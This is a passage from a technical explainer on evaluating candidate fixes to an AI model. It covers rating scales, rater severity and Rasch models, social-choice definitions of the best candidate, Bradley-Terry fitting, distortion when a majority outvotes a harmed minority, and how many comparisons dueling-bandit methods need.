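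Extra categories limit how much information is lost when a scale is badly placed. If a candidate's average lies two standard deviations above the center of the best five-category scale, 78% of its outputs get the top rating, yet the ratings still keep 56% of the information. The developer can also split the crowded category. If 97.7% of outputs pass, adding a higher grade that half of all outputs earn raises the information kept from 13% to 70%. As Cabral Farias and Brossier note from a known inequality, adding a boundary never reduces the information, as long as judges apply every boundary consistently.

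The gain from finer grades matters when the developer wants to know which fix is better overall. If the developer only cares whether replies are harmful, finer grades among the harmless replies help estimate the rate of harmful ones only if the assumed curve is accurate in its tail.

Ceiling effects are easy to find in real ratings. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzes the scores that 15 trained raters gave news summaries, from 1 to 7, on four qualities. Most raters seldom used the low scores and often gave a 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. For 371 summaries with at least two raters, the factual accuracy scores matched exactly 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was only 0.50. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may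 have been unable to tell a 6 from a 7.

### Does a longer scale help in practice?

The calculation assumes that a rating sorts an underlying quality into categories with fixed boundaries, so changing the scale should change only how much detail the ratings record. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that changing the scale also changes raters' judgments.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale for four benchmarks, but on 0–10 for open-ended chat and on 0–100 for sentence similarity. With 25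 items per benchmark, such differences could easily be chance. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers and not how many categories a scale should have.

The type of task mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, reliability for sentence similarity was 0.978 for the human panel and 0.969 for the models. For summaries, it was 0.930 for the human panel and 0.573 for the models. The human panel was twice as large, but that explains only a small part of the gap on summaries.

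In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, using 16 scale designs. The scales had from 3 to 21 points and differed in whether they allowed fractions and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average, and moved 18% to 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Some of this is rounding, since a three-point scale has no value between the middle and the top.

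Toxicity scores were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Jo and colleagues suggest that negative numbers make little sense for a quality that can only be absent or present to some degree. The models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint. Sycophancy is also either absent or present to some degree, so a scale for it should probably start at 0 for none. Adding a detailed rubric barely changed the instability.

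The study tracked individual texts and didn't test whether a change of scale would reorder candidates. A shift that affects every candidate equally wouldn't change their order. But the results are a good reason to use one scale for the whole search, because a developer can't safely pool verdicts from different scales.

### Lenient and strict raters

Raters also differ in severity, meaning that some give lower scores than others for the same output. Suppose fixes A and B are equally good, but one rater averages 4.2 out of 5 and another 3.4. If the lenient rater judges 70% of A's outputs and 30% of B's, and the other rater judges the rest, A averages 3.96 and B 3.64. This false lead of 0.32 is the difference in severity, 0.8, times the difference in the lenient rater's share, 0.4. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would make the lead look more certain without shrinking it.

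Random assignment turns this bias into noise, but how much noise depends on what the developer randomizes. Suppose severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and everything else that affects a rating has a standard deviation of 1 point. One hundred raters give 16 ratings each, which uses up the budget of 1,600:

| Assignment | Standard error of the difference between two candidates | Ratings needed for equal precision |
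|---|---|---|
| Each rater judges a single candidate, chosen at random | 0.32 | 5 times as many |
| Each rater judges 16 outputs drawn at random from all candidates | 0.16 | 1.25 times as many |
| Each rater judges one output of every candidate | 0.14 | baseline |

When each rater judges a single candidate, that candidate's 100 ratings come from about six people and carry about as much information as 25 independent ratings. If a bound or sequential test treats them as 100 independent ratings, its guarantee doesn't hold. If every rater judges every candidate instead, each rater's severity cancels out of the difference between their ratings of two candidates, and that difference counts as one independent observation.

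Elimination rules can upset this balance. If new raters join after the first cut, they score only the surviving candidates, so differences in average scores over all rounds reflect rater severity as well as quality. The developer can avoid this by comparing two candidates only on ratings from people who judged both.

A very lenient rater gives nearly everything the top score, which creates a ceiling effect that a stricter rater's scores don't have. Even a perfectly balanced design can't recover the distinctions that the lenient rater didn't record.

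### The many-facet Rasch model

Sometimes the developer has already collected ratings from an uneven mix of people. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, correct such data with the many-facet Rasch model. It extends the ordered logit idea by giving each source of variation its own term:

ln(P(category k)/P(category k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

Here θₙ is the quality of candidate n, δᵢ is the difficulty of item i, αⱼ is the severity of rater j, and τₖ is the threshold between categories k − 1 and k. An item may be a prompt or a question on the rating form, such as "Is the reply honest?" All the terms are in logits (log-odds units). If an average rater is equally likely to call an output "good" or "acceptable", a rater who is 1 logit stricter chooses "good" over "acceptable" 27% of the time.

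The software estimates all the terms together, so a good rating counts for more when it comes from a strict rater on a difficult prompt. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version with separate thresholds for each rater, which also detects centrality, a rater's tendency to stay in the middle of the scale.

Rater severity can be separated from quality only if raters' assignments overlap. Suppose some raters judge only fixes A and B, while others judge only C and D. Higher ratings for C and D could then mean better fixes or more lenient raters, and collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't show which. If the two groups share a few outputs, the difference in severity can be estimated, but the estimate may be imprecise. For example, if one rater from each group scores the same ten outputs, with a random error of 1 point per rating, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.45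 points. That error affects every comparison of A or B with C or D. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output as well as overlap between raters.

In the reanalysis, the correction changed the ranking of 19 sources of summaries. By raw averages, the model T5 was the best of the trained systems. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. However, the reanalysis could not estimate a joint model with a term for each system, so it fitted the Rasch model to each system separately. The new order is less trustworthy than one from a joint fit because the separate fits don't share an estimate of each rater's severity.

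The model also assumes that a rater is equally strict with every candidate and every kind of content. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested this with nine language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. It placed the models on a scale calibrated with 11,143 human raters. All nine had a lower bar for calling a comment hateful than the median person. Their strictness also varied with the group a comment attacked, significantly in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. For four models, reversing the order of the questions significantly raised the bar. A single severity term can't correct such differences, and if they favor one candidate's style, they will inflate its estimated quality.

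Sachdeva and Boudol also found questions on which the models' thresholds were out of order. In this statistical model, that means some middle category is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is, so the scale has fewer useful categories than it appears to have. The nine models still agreed closely on some of these questions, so high agreement doesn't show that a scale works.

Correcting for severity doesn't make different kinds of rater interchangeable either. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model separately to 8 human and 17 LLM raters of the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, rising to 0.69 when the comparison was between the three human experts and the seven larger LLMs.

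Even then, people and model judges had difficulty with different judgments. Cong and colleagues measured how far ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. The deviations were large in 75% of cases for model judges and 51% for people when rating factual consistency with the article, compared with 35% and 57% when rating coherence. Human audits can correct some model judges' errors that severity terms alone cannot.

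Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI evaluations often produce data unlike those from the human tests for which item response models were developed. A developer who can still choose who judges what should therefore prefer a balanced assignment, which removes constant differences in severity between raters without a model.

### Ratings or comparisons?

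Another way to cancel out differences in raters' severity is to show each rater two outputs and ask which is better, since a strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer. But *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that a comparison can't express that both outputs are bad. If every fix leaves the model dangerously sycophantic, comparisons will still produce a winner. A developer with a minimum standard therefore needs some ratings, even if they are only pass-or-fail verdicts on the winner.

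When the aim is only to rank the fixes, whether comparing outputs works better than rating them depends on the rating scale. Under the normal model, one comparison between two nearly equal fixes gives 64% of the information about their difference that exact measurements of both outputs would give. Two pass-or-fail ratings give the same share if their threshold is ideally placed, but only 13% if 97.7% of outputs pass. A well-placed five-point scale gives 92%, so it beats comparison as long as the same raters judge both fixes. If that scale is so easy that 78% of outputs get the top rating, it gives 56%, and comparison is better. A comparison between nearly equal fixes doesn't lose information when most outputs are good, because each output serves as the threshold for the other.

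A developer can also combine ratings and comparisons. Katoch and colleagues do this with a model in which a single latent quality for each candidate explains both. In almost all settings they simulated with 30 candidates, the model recovered the true order from fewer judgments than simple averages did.

Neither format removes a bias that all the judges share, such as a liking for flattery.

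## Which candidate is best when judges only compare pairs?

When judges compare outputs in pairs, each fix has a win probability against every other fix, counting a tie as half a win, instead of a score of its own. Sixteen fixes make 120 pairs, each with its own win probability. A developer who knew all 120 probabilities exactly would still have to decide how to use them to pick a fix.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, offers several ways to do this. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey its use with human feedback on AI. Four definitions of the best candidate matter here:

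| Choice | Definition | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | beats every other candidate with probability above one half | no |
| Borda winner | has the highest Borda score, which is the average of its win probabilities against the others | yes, but candidates can tie |
| Copeland winner | beats the largest number of other candidates, by any margin | yes, but candidates can tie |
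| Maximal lottery | a random mixture of candidates that no candidate beats on average | yes |

The maximal lottery comes from game theory. Suppose two players each secretly pick a fix, and the one whose fix the judge prefers wins. Both players face the same win probabilities, so neither has an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a way of picking at random, the maximal lottery, that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

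If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner, and the maximal lottery picks it every time. The Borda winner can be a different candidate. Suppose there are ten fixes, including B and C, with these win probabilities:

| | Against B | Against C | Against each of the other eight | Borda score | Victories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 8 |
| C | 0.51 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 9 |
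| Each of the other eight | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

C is the Condorcet winner, but B has by far the highest Borda score. For most purposes a safety team should want B. Choosing B over C loses very little, because judges prefer C's output to B's only 51% of the time. If the current system is one of the other eight, B beats it in 90% of comparisons and C beats it in 51%.

C's record should also worry a safety team. Its win probabilities would be the same whether its output was the best of the ten 51% of the time and the worst 49% of the time, or judges could not decide how it compared with anything and guessed.

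The argument for C is that no rival would win a majority against it. B's high score also comes from beating eight fixes that the developer may never use, and without them C would have the higher Borda score, 0.51 to 0.49. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda score rewards widely acceptable candidates and penalizes divisive ones. Critics reply that this favors bland compromises.

### Copies of a weak candidate

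The Borda score averages over the whole field, so it depends on which other candidates the developer includes. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example in which 62 of 100 voters prefer one candidate, here called F, to another, G. F's Borda score is 0.62 and G's is 0.38. Adding a copy of G that every voter ranks just below the original makes G the winner. F also beats the copy 62% of the time, so its score stays at 0.62. G beats the copy every time, so its score rises to (0.38 + 1)/2 = 0.69.

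Adding an exact copy of a third candidate can also change which candidate leads. Suppose F beats G 60% of the time, and W is a weak fix that loses to F 60% of the time and to G 75% of the time. F leads with a Borda score of 0.60 to G's 0.575. If a copy of W is added, F still has 0.60 but G rises to 0.63, because G's average now counts its win rate against W twice.

An automated search for fixes can easily produce such copies, for example by rewording one system prompt several times. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count "badly violates" independence of clones, the principle that adding a copy should not change the result.

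*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) develops this principle for learning from human comparisons. Its remedy weights each output by how much of the space of possible outputs lies closer to it than to any other candidate output, so outputs in a crowded region count for less. The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity. With 16 fixes, a developer can apply the same idea by hand, grouping near-copies and giving each group the weight of one candidate. If each copy of W has half weight, G's score returns to 0.575.

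Copies of a weak candidate can't displace a Condorcet winner, because the winner beats the copies too. Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies in general, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change them, no matter how close it is to the original.

### When preferences form a cycle

A Condorcet winner may not exist even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank three fixes in the order F, G, H, another third in the order G, H, F, and the rest in the order H, F, G. Then F beats G, G beats H, and H beats F, each two thirds of the time. All three have the same Borda score and one victory each, and the maximal lottery picks each a third of the time.

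If the margins differ, Borda and the maximal lottery can favor different candidates. Suppose F beats G 70% of the time, G beats H 60% of the time and H beats F 55% of the time. F has the highest Borda score, 0.575, but the maximal lottery picks H 57% of the time, F 29% and G 14%. In a cycle of three, each candidate's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Each candidate wins exactly half the time against an opponent drawn from this lottery.

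A developer could use such a mixture by picking a fix at random for each conversation. This is unattractive for a safety fix, because the developer would have to test and monitor three systems instead of one.

Real preference data can contain cycles. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports one in Chatbot Arena votes on tasks involving images. Voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.0 Flash. SERPANT's shortcut of inferring a third result from two others would have given a wrong result for these models.

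Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp was still the best model despite the cycle, because it beat all the others. Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in all seven datasets they studied and cycles in four of them. The datasets covered text, images, video and search. A cycle among lower-ranked candidates does not affect the choice of the best if one candidate is clearly ahead. In one image-generation dataset, for example, the best of eight models won 60% to 74% of its comparisons with each of the others.

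This evidence is weaker than it looks. Gharat and colleagues used only models with published prices, or models that voters had compared with every other model in the selection, and they treated the observed win rates as exact. The cycle in the image-generation data depends on win rates of 51% and 52%, and three equally good models would form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time. If several fixes to one model are nearly equally good, there may be no Condorcet winner, or the winner's lead may be too small to detect.

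*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in Chatbot Arena results comes from cycles, which no single score per model could reproduce. For 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, this share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from noise alone. Most of the variation therefore fits a single ranking.

A judge can also be inconsistent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, three model judges compared pairs of answers to the same question. Their choices formed cycles in 4.7% of the tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

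### The Bradley-Terry model

Most rankings from comparisons, including Chatbot Arena's, use a model that rules out cycles. The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate i a latent utility θᵢ, an unobserved number for its quality, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The curve on the right is the link function, here logistic, which turns a difference in latent utility into a win probability. It equals one half when the utilities are equal and flattens out near 0 and 1.

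The model requires odds to multiply across any three candidates. If F beats G with odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%) and G beats H with odds of 3 to 1 (75%), F must beat H with odds of 4.5 to 1 (82%). If this holds for every three candidates, the candidate with the highest utility is the Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winner, so the developer doesn't have to choose between these definitions of the best candidate.

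Software fits the model by finding the utilities that make the observed results most probable. At the best fit, each candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Halpern and colleagues show that if data are unlimited and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted utilities therefore rank candidates by Borda score, even if the model is wrong.

The model is badly wrong for the ten fixes above. C is slightly better than B, so the model could be right only if C beat the weak fixes about 90% of the time. When fitted to the true win probabilities, it ranks B first and predicts that B beats C 83% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. A developer won't notice this error from the fitted utilities alone, but can catch it by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for every important pair.

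When the model is wrong, the ranking also depends on which pairs the developer compares most often. If judges compared B with C more than about 156 times as often as every other pair, the fitted model would put C first. An elimination rule that drops the eight weak fixes early and uses the remaining comparisons on the other two could have this effect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

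### How a mild majority outvotes a harmed minority

The Bradley-Terry model treats all judges as if they shared one set of utilities. Gölz and colleagues instead let every user have their own. Each user i assigns candidate X a utility uᵢ(X) between 0 and 1, and prefers X to Y with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y)))).

The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably users choose the option with higher utility to them. At β = 4.6, a user who values one fix at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time. The developer observes only the average of these probabilities over all users.

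Suppose X is a prompt that most users find slightly warmer than Y, but that answers people in distress in a way they find harmful. With β = 4.6:

| | Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of preferring X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 85% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Users in distress | 15% | 0 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Average over all users | | 0.765 | 0.8 | 52% |

X wins 52% of comparisons although Y has the higher average utility. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because X would also win 52% of the time if every user valued Y at 0.8 and X at about 0.82. In that case, X would be better.

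This happens because the link function is curved. The harm to users in distress is eight times as large as the benefit to everyone else, but it moves those users' choices only about four times as far from an even chance. If the link function were straight, the average win probability would depend only on the difference between the two average utilities, and the developer could infer that difference from the votes.

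### How much average utility can a developer lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion. The distortion of a rule that chooses from comparisons is the average utility of the best candidate divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that the choice may be worth only half as much to the average user as the best candidate. This measure assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling error.

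The slope of the link function shows how large the loss can be. A small difference d in utility moves a user's choice probability about βd/4 away from 1/2. The largest possible difference, 1, moves it by less than 1/2. Per unit of utility, a mild preference can therefore count about β/2 times as much as a strong one.

Gölz and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for every rule. In their construction, a minority values one special candidate at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values the special candidate at 0 and the rest at a small positive amount. For example, suppose β = 4.6, the minority is 19% of users, and the majority values each of the other candidates at 0.1. Both candidates in any comparison are then equally likely to win, so the votes contain no information about which candidate is special. But the special candidate's average utility is 0.19, while every other candidate's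 is 0.08.

With many candidates, a rule would find the special one only by luck. As the majority's preference becomes weaker and the minority shrinks to match, the ratio approaches

(β/2)·(1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)),

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 for large β. If each user makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee less distortion than this for any number of candidates.

The bound rises with β, so more reliable choices make the worst case worse. When choices are noisy, how often people choose X indicates how strongly they prefer it, but almost perfectly reliable choices show only which candidate each person prefers.

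The maximal lottery achieves this bound, so no rule does better in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda rule's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the bound, or 5.5 at β = 4.6. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered that upper limit to twice the bound, or 4.7, and proved the same limit for the Copeland rule. With only two candidates, choosing the one that wins more often achieves the bound itself, 2.34.

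Asking judges to pick their favorite from the whole field can be much worse. Suppose 87% of users value fifteen similar fixes at 1 and a sixteenth at 0, while the other 13% have the opposite preferences. The fifteen fixes split the majority's votes and get about 6% each, so the sixteenth wins with 11%. Its average utility is 0.13, compared with 0.87 for each of the others. Alipour and Goyal prove that this rule's distortion can grow with the number of candidates, whereas their limits for Borda and Copeland don't depend on that number.

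These ratios can exaggerate the practical loss. As Alipour and Goyal point out, the model assumes that people respond to differences in utility, but distortion measures a ratio. Choosing a candidate worth 0.01 over one worth 0.02 gives a distortion of 2 but loses only 0.01 in utility. With two candidates and β = 4.6, choosing the one that wins more often lowers average utility by at most about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still a large loss for a safety fix, and it can fall mostly on one group.

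### What extra information would reveal the harm

The simplest remedy is to ask each judge for several comparisons and record which ones came from the same judge. Suppose each judge compares X and Y on ten prompts, with independent errors. In the example, about 15% of judges would choose Y at least nine times. If every judge preferred X very slightly, fewer than 1% would, even though X's total share of votes would be 52% in both cases.

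Even two comparisons per person can be enough in theory. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of user types, while one cannot. But the developer has to analyze each person's answers together. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to any rule that rarely picks a candidate that loses to all the others. This includes both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries.

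Halpern and colleagues also mention that asking people to choose the best of three outputs can reveal more about their utilities than asking them to choose between two, and that the time someone takes to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. If the harm depends more on the prompt than on the person, the developer should also break down the results by type of prompt, since X could win 52% of comparisons overall and still lose nearly all of them on one topic.

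Having users pass or fail each reply based on whether it is harmful would be more direct. X would fail with 15% of users and Y with none, if the users X harms recognize the harm.

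## How many pairwise comparisons does it take to find the winner?

To show which of two fixes judges prefer, a developer needs about 10 comparisons if one wins 90% of the time, about 150 if it wins 60%, and about 15,000 if it wins 51%. These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality with an allowed error probability of δ = 0.05. If the better fix's win probability exceeds one half by Δ, its chance of winning no more than half of n comparisons is at most exp(−2nΔ²), so n must be at least ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²) to keep this bound at or below δ.

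K candidates make K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The developer's 16 fixes make 120 pairs, so a budget of 1,600 comparisons allows only 13 per pair. Researchers call the problem of choosing which pairs to compare "dueling bandits". How many comparisons the developer can save by choosing well depends on how they define the best candidate.

### Random opponents and the Borda winner

The Borda winner is the simplest to find, because the search reduces to an ordinary bandit problem. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) describes this "Borda reduction". To score a candidate, the developer repeatedly picks one of the others at random, asks a judge to compare the two, and records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average of these results approaches the candidate's Borda score, which is its average win probability against the others.

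Each candidate now has yes-or-no verdicts with a fixed average, which is all that methods such as uniform allocation, sequential halving and LUCB require. Their guarantees therefore apply to Borda scores just as they do to pass rates, even if preferences form cycles or cannot be explained by a latent utility.

In the earlier example of ten fixes, B beat eight weak fixes 90% of the time but lost to C 51% of the time, while C beat every rival 51% of the time. B's Borda score is 0.34 higher than C's and 0.40 higher than the others'. By Hoeffding's inequality, finding B with 95% confidence takes 450 comparisons, with each fix compared against 45 randomly chosen opponents. Confirming C as the Condorcet winner by comparing it with each of its nine rivals would take about 135,000 comparisons.

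The developer must keep drawing opponents from the full list, including candidates that an elimination rule has dropped, because otherwise each cut changes what the scores measure. Beat the Mean, an older method, draws opponents only from the survivors, but its guarantee requires win probabilities that roughly follow a single ranking.

Jamieson and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. If there are at least four candidates and all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, the expected number of comparisons is at least

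(1/90)·ln(1/(2δ))·Σᵢ 1/(s* − sᵢ)²,

where s* is the best Borda score, sᵢ is candidate i's, and δ is at most 0.15. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, playing random opponents achieves this.

Choosing opponents at random wastes comparisons when only a few opponents separate the leaders. Suppose two of 16 fixes tie with each other and do equally well against 13 of the others, but one beats the last opponent 90% of the time and the other beats it 60% of the time. Their win rates differ by 0.3 against that opponent but by only 0.02 when averaged over all 15 opponents, so the bound requires about 7,500 comparisons for each fix. If both fixes were compared only with that last opponent, 34 comparisons each would be enough.

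In each round, Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm draws one opponent and compares it with every remaining candidate. It drops a candidate whose Borda score is clearly too low, or one that does clearly worse than a rival against the few opponents that most separate the two. In two collections of web search rankings, a few opponents were enough to show which candidate had the higher score. But the second test can drop the candidate with the highest Borda score if many small differences outweigh the few large ones.

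Live experiments call for a different approach, because users see every output that the developer compares. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, study how to keep cumulative regret low in this case. In the version of their method that did best in their experiments, two ordinary bandit algorithms each choose one of the two outputs, and each counts a win as a reward of 1. They conjectured a regret guarantee for this version and proved guarantees for two others. The proofs assume that each candidate has a latent utility and that win probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility. The Borda reduction needs neither assumption.

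### Any clear defeat is enough

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so a candidate that loses to anyone can't be one. The opponent that beats it doesn't have to be the winner. Suppose five fixes have these win probabilities, where each row shows how often that fix beats the one at the top of the column:

| | P | Q | R | S | T | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
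| Q | 0.49 | – | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.75 | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | – | 0.25 |

P is the Condorcet winner, but it barely beats Q, the runner-up by Borda score. If the developer compares every fix with P, nearly all the comparisons go to this near tie. But R beats Q 75% of the time, so 24 comparisons with R are enough to rule Q out:

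| Fix to rule out | Comparisons with P | Comparisons with its strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 14,979 | 24 (R) |
| R | 38 | 38 (P) |
| S | 38 | 13 (Q) |
| T | 17 | 10 (Q) |
| Total | 15,072 | 85 |

Each of the four tests can use the full 5% error rate, because the developer names the wrong fix only if the test of the true winner gives the wrong result.

After these 85 comparisons, the developer still doesn't know whether P beats Q. The developer can conclude that P is the winner only by assuming that a Condorcet winner exists, because each of the other four fixes has lost to another fix. If P won 49% of its comparisons with Q, then P would beat R, R would beat Q and Q would beat P. No Condorcet winner would exist, but the same 85 comparisons would still lead the developer to choose P.

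### Searching for an opponent and certifying the defeat

The developer doesn't know in advance that R is the fix to test Q against. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, worked out what it costs to find out. The best earlier guarantee of its kind, from a 2024 algorithm by Arnab Maiti and colleagues, was on the order of

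ln(1/δ)·Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is the winner's gap over candidate i. For the five fixes the sum is 10,061, and Q alone contributes 10,000.

Saad and colleagues split the comparisons needed to rule out a candidate into two stages. Suppose s of the K candidates beat it by a gap of at least Δ. The developer has to try about K/s opponents to find one of them, and each trial takes about 1/Δ² comparisons, so the search takes about K/(sΔ²) comparisons. Confirming with confidence 1 − δ that this opponent beats the candidate then takes another ln(1/δ)/Δ².

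For example, suppose a fix in a field of 16 loses to one opponent 90% of the time and to eight others 70% of the time. Ignoring constants, finding the strongest opponent takes 100 comparisons and certifying the defeat takes 19 at δ = 0.05, for a total of 119. Finding one of the eight weaker opponents takes only 50, but certifying that defeat takes 75, for a total of 125. At δ = 0.001, the totals are 143 and 223, so a stricter error limit makes it more worthwhile to look for the strongest opponent.

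The total is the sum of these comparison counts over all candidates except the winner, plus an extra ln(1/δ)·K/(sΔ²) for the candidate with the hardest search. The extra term is needed because a high-confidence guarantee has to allow for an unlucky search. Up to logarithmic factors, Saad and colleagues' algorithm achieves the smaller of this total, with the best s for each candidate, and the older bound. It doesn't require the gaps or the values of s as input.

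The algorithm starts with a guess at the number of comparisons needed and divides it among several rounds. In each round it does the following:

1. For every remaining candidate, search the whole field for a strong opponent, using a variant of sequential halving. Candidates that have already dropped out can still serve as opponents.
2. Compare the candidate with that opponent again, to get a fresh estimate of the gap.
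3. Estimate how the candidate does against the harder of its remaining rivals, at a point between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of its gaps.
4. Add the two estimates, counting the first only if it is negative, and drop the eighth of the candidates with the lowest totals.

The third step protects a winner that is nearly tied with one rival. The winner's gap against that rival is close to zero, so the first estimate hardly separates it from weak candidates, even though it may clearly beat most of the other candidates.

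At the end, the algorithm certifies the survivor if the scores at every cut were clearly negative, which shows that the dropped candidates had each lost to another candidate, or if the survivor clearly beats each of the others in direct comparisons. If both checks fail, the algorithm doubles its guess and starts again.

Saad and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match this number of comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For certification, when win probabilities are between 25% and 75%, any reliable method needs on average at least a quarter of ln(1/(4δ)) times the sum of 1/Δ² over the losing candidates, where Δ is now the gap in each one's worst defeat. For the search, they rearranged each candidate's defeats among its opponents so that a method has no information about where to look. For some such arrangement, any reliable method has at least a δ chance of needing the full number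 of search comparisons.

An earlier method by Zohar Karnin (2016) first roughly estimates the winner and each loser's strongest opponent, then verifies only those K − 1 defeats at the strict error rate. When δ is very small, it can need fewer comparisons on average than Saad and colleagues' bound, but an unlucky run can take up to about K times the average, which matters to a developer with a fixed budget. The first phase also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of candidates.

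In simulations with 64 candidates, Saad and colleagues' algorithm needed fewer comparisons than Maiti's at every tested strength of the informative comparisons. Karnin's method was sometimes competitive at this size, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the number of candidates increased from 100 to 900. All three methods ran with rescaled constants because those in the proofs are very conservative.

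The published algorithm needs at least about 2,660 comparisons to run on 16 candidates, which is more than this developer's whole budget. But the developer can still apply the theory by hand. If one fix clearly beats several others in the first batch, it makes sense to test the remaining doubtful fixes against it, even if it doesn't look like the eventual winner.

### When some comparisons cost more

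A candidate that writes longer replies or runs on a larger model costs more to test. Gharat and colleagues let each candidate have its own known cost cᵢ, so that comparing i with j costs cᵢ + cⱼ. If a Condorcet winner exists, any method with error rate δ then has

expected cost ≥ ln(1/(4δ))·Σₘ minₙ (cₘ + cₙ)/d(pₘₙ).

The sum runs over every candidate m except the winner, and the minimum is over the opponents n that beat m. d(p) = p·ln(2p) + (1 − p)·ln(2(1 − p)) is the average evidence against m from one comparison when m wins with probability p. For small gaps Δ, it is about 2Δ². The best opponent for ruling out a candidate is therefore the one that gives the most evidence per dollar.

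If every comparison takes the same effort, the bound for the five fixes is about 42 comparisons at δ = 0.05. The bound depends heavily on one entry in the table, how often Q beats R. If that were 55%, Q would lose only to P, and only narrowly, and the bound would rise to about 8,100.

Gharat and colleagues' algorithm is a cost-aware version of Track-and-Stop, which keeps each candidate's share of the judgments close to ideal. It stops when the results support one candidate as the winner much more strongly than any other. As δ approaches zero, the algorithm's cost approaches the lower bound.

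In the paper's three-candidate example, the first candidate beats the second 63% of the time and the third 65%, and the second beats the third 60%. When the first costs four times as much as the others, the ideal plan never compares it with the third. Instead, 63% of the comparisons are between the two cheaper candidates, and the rest are between the first and second. By the formula, this plan costs only 4% less than the plan that ignores prices. If the first candidate costs 19 times as much, the saving is 33%.

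In tests using real win rates from four Chatbot Arena datasets, the algorithm cost only 2.4% to 5.9% less than the same algorithm without price information. A cost-aware adaptation of Karnin's method cost about four to nine times as much on three of the datasets and more than ten times as much on the fourth.

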